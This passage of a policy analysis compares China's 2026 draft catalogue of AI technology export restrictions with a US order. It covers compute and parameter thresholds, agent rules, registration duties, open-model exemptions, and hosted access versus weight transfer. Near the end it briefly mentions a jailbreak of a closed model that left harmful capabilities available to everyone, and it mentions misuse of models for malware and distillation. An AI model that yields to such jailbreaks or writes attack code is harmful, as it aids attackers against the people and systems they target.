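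The draft that followed was much closer to light registration. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The catalogue has existed since 2001. When the Ministry of Commerce last revised it, in July 2025, the ministry explained that nobody may export a banned technology and that a restricted one needs a licence. Companies may freely export everything else if they register the contract.

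The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Rong:

- Training the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for its weights.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The training-compute threshold is ten times the one EU law uses to presume that a model may carry systemic risk, so the Chinese test covers fewer models. The ranking test doesn't go out of date as models improve, because a model drops out of the top ten once enough others overtake it. But a developer can't know during training whether its model will rank that high. Rong doesn't say which ranking would count, and rankings of AI models often differ.

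Whatever a model's size, the draft would ban its export if it was trained on China's "core data" and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data", according to *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Among its rules for agents, the draft would restrict the export of planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. It would ban the export of high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

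The ministry's first reason was security. It would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find vulnerabilities. Earlier rules of this kind caused problems because attackers and defenders use the same tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on "intrusion software". According to Cody, the definition was vague enough to cover legitimate security testing, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its own proposed rule after researchers and companies objected.

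China also wanted to stop foreign companies from buying its AI firms. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off. Blocking the purchase would have made less sense if China had only wanted to keep foreigners from using the agent.

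### Open models and hosted access under the draft

The draft would have little effect on China's best-known open models because the announcement exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong reports that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its place in the top ten would be enough to include it. The exemption covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu keeps closed.

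Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) notes that past open-source models are exempt, while future ones can get automatic licences. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said companies could essentially export as soon as they had filed. An automatic licence doesn't keep weights in China, but the government would learn which powerful models its companies were about to publish and would have a procedure in place if it later decided to refuse some.

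The spokesperson said the main question for other kinds of foreign business is whether restricted technology leaves China. Companies may therefore let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website. They may also supply lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, although a Chinese company using its own cloud there could get one automatically.

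The Bureau of Industry and Security drew roughly this distinction in its 2014 opinion on online software, and Lutnick's letter later departed from it. The exception for lightweight versions is harder to explain, since a customer who runs a model on a laptop has a copy of its weights. The ministry presumably thinks these versions are too weak to matter, but if so, the exception will need revising as small models improve.

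### Registration and the wait for a final catalogue

The licensing rules are still a draft, but a duty to register took effect on October 16. It lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force, and it applies to exports that had begun but were not complete. A company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad
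- licenses technology from China for use abroad
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign entity
- carries out another kind of export that the ministry has told it to register.

The company reports the technology's recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The announcement does not mention any approval, so the company has to inform the government but does not need a licence. The last item lets the ministry extend the duty by notice, much like an American "is informed" letter but with milder consequences.

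The account Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can continue with their commercial plans "as usual", though the account had an obvious interest in calming the market. ChinaTechNews points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so registration didn't open a new market to it. The two cases show that the procedure can take less than a week, but not how the ministry would respond to an export it disliked.

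The public could comment on the draft until November 15. By early December the ministry did not appear to have published a final catalogue or its response to the comments, so companies still had to register. Earlier revisions took longer. The ministry published one draft in December 2022 and the final version on December 21, 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). It opened the next revision for comment on January 2, 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and issued the final catalogue that July. At those speeds, the AI rules would become final between late April and October 2027.

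The AI limits may change before then. Lawyers who took part in the earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had already revised some of the limits as the industry developed, and that companies now wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

### Controlling weights or controlling access

China's draft would restrict the transfer of powerful models but not hosted access to them. The US order restricted both, a step that Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington, but the two governments were trying to prevent different things. The table compares how each measure would apply to a closed model that it covers, based on the Commerce Department's interpretation of the US order.

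| Event | China's draft | US order of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign hacker asks the hosted model for attack code | Not covered | Needs a licence |
| A foreign developer distils the model through an API | Not covered | Needs a licence |
| A foreign company installs the weights on its own servers | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| A foreign researcher works with the weights in the developer's home office | Apparently not covered | Needs a licence |
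| A foreign company buys the developer | Must register now, and would probably need a licence later | Not directly covered |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Unclear, because export law excludes published software |

China's draft rule would protect unpublished technology and keep foreign buyers from acquiring it by buying a company. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service from using a restricted Chinese model through its API, or a rival developer from training on the model's answers. This gap is odd because the ministry justifies the rule partly by the danger of AI-written malware. To prevent these uses of hosted models, China would have to rely on developers' safeguards and other laws.

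The gap helps Chinese developers commercially because they can go on selling access worldwide, which gives foreign customers less reason to look for another supplier. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with the United States, which it says divides countries into blocs and keeps the best AI for its own side. China isn't entirely neutral either. According to Xinhua, the ministry said the revision was not aimed at any country, but it also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

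The US order stopped the uses that officials feared most while the models were offline. It had no effect on Kimi, DeepSeek or GPT-5.5, and it could not remove anything that rivals had already copied. Once the models were back online, a hacker with a false identity could try to use them again. Officials could have kept the order in force longer, but every extra week would have given customers more reason to leave.

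A rule like China's, which covers transfers of model weights, would have done almost nothing about the problem in June. Anthropic doesn't hand over the weights of Fable 5, so requiring a licence to transfer them would have affected the company little and left the jailbreak available to everyone. Such a rule also can't prevent theft, because a thief would ignore it. To do that, a government would have to require better security at the developer, which neither the draft nor the order does.

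If the danger comes from people using a model, selling its riskiest abilities only to organisations the developer has checked would probably work better than either measure. Anthropic already does this with Mythos, and OpenAI does it with the strongest cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This approach keeps those abilities from most hackers without shutting out ordinary customers, though the South Korean company on Anthropic's list shows that the checks can miss something. The approach stops working once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and under China's draft, a Chinese developer that wanted to do so would get its licence automatically.
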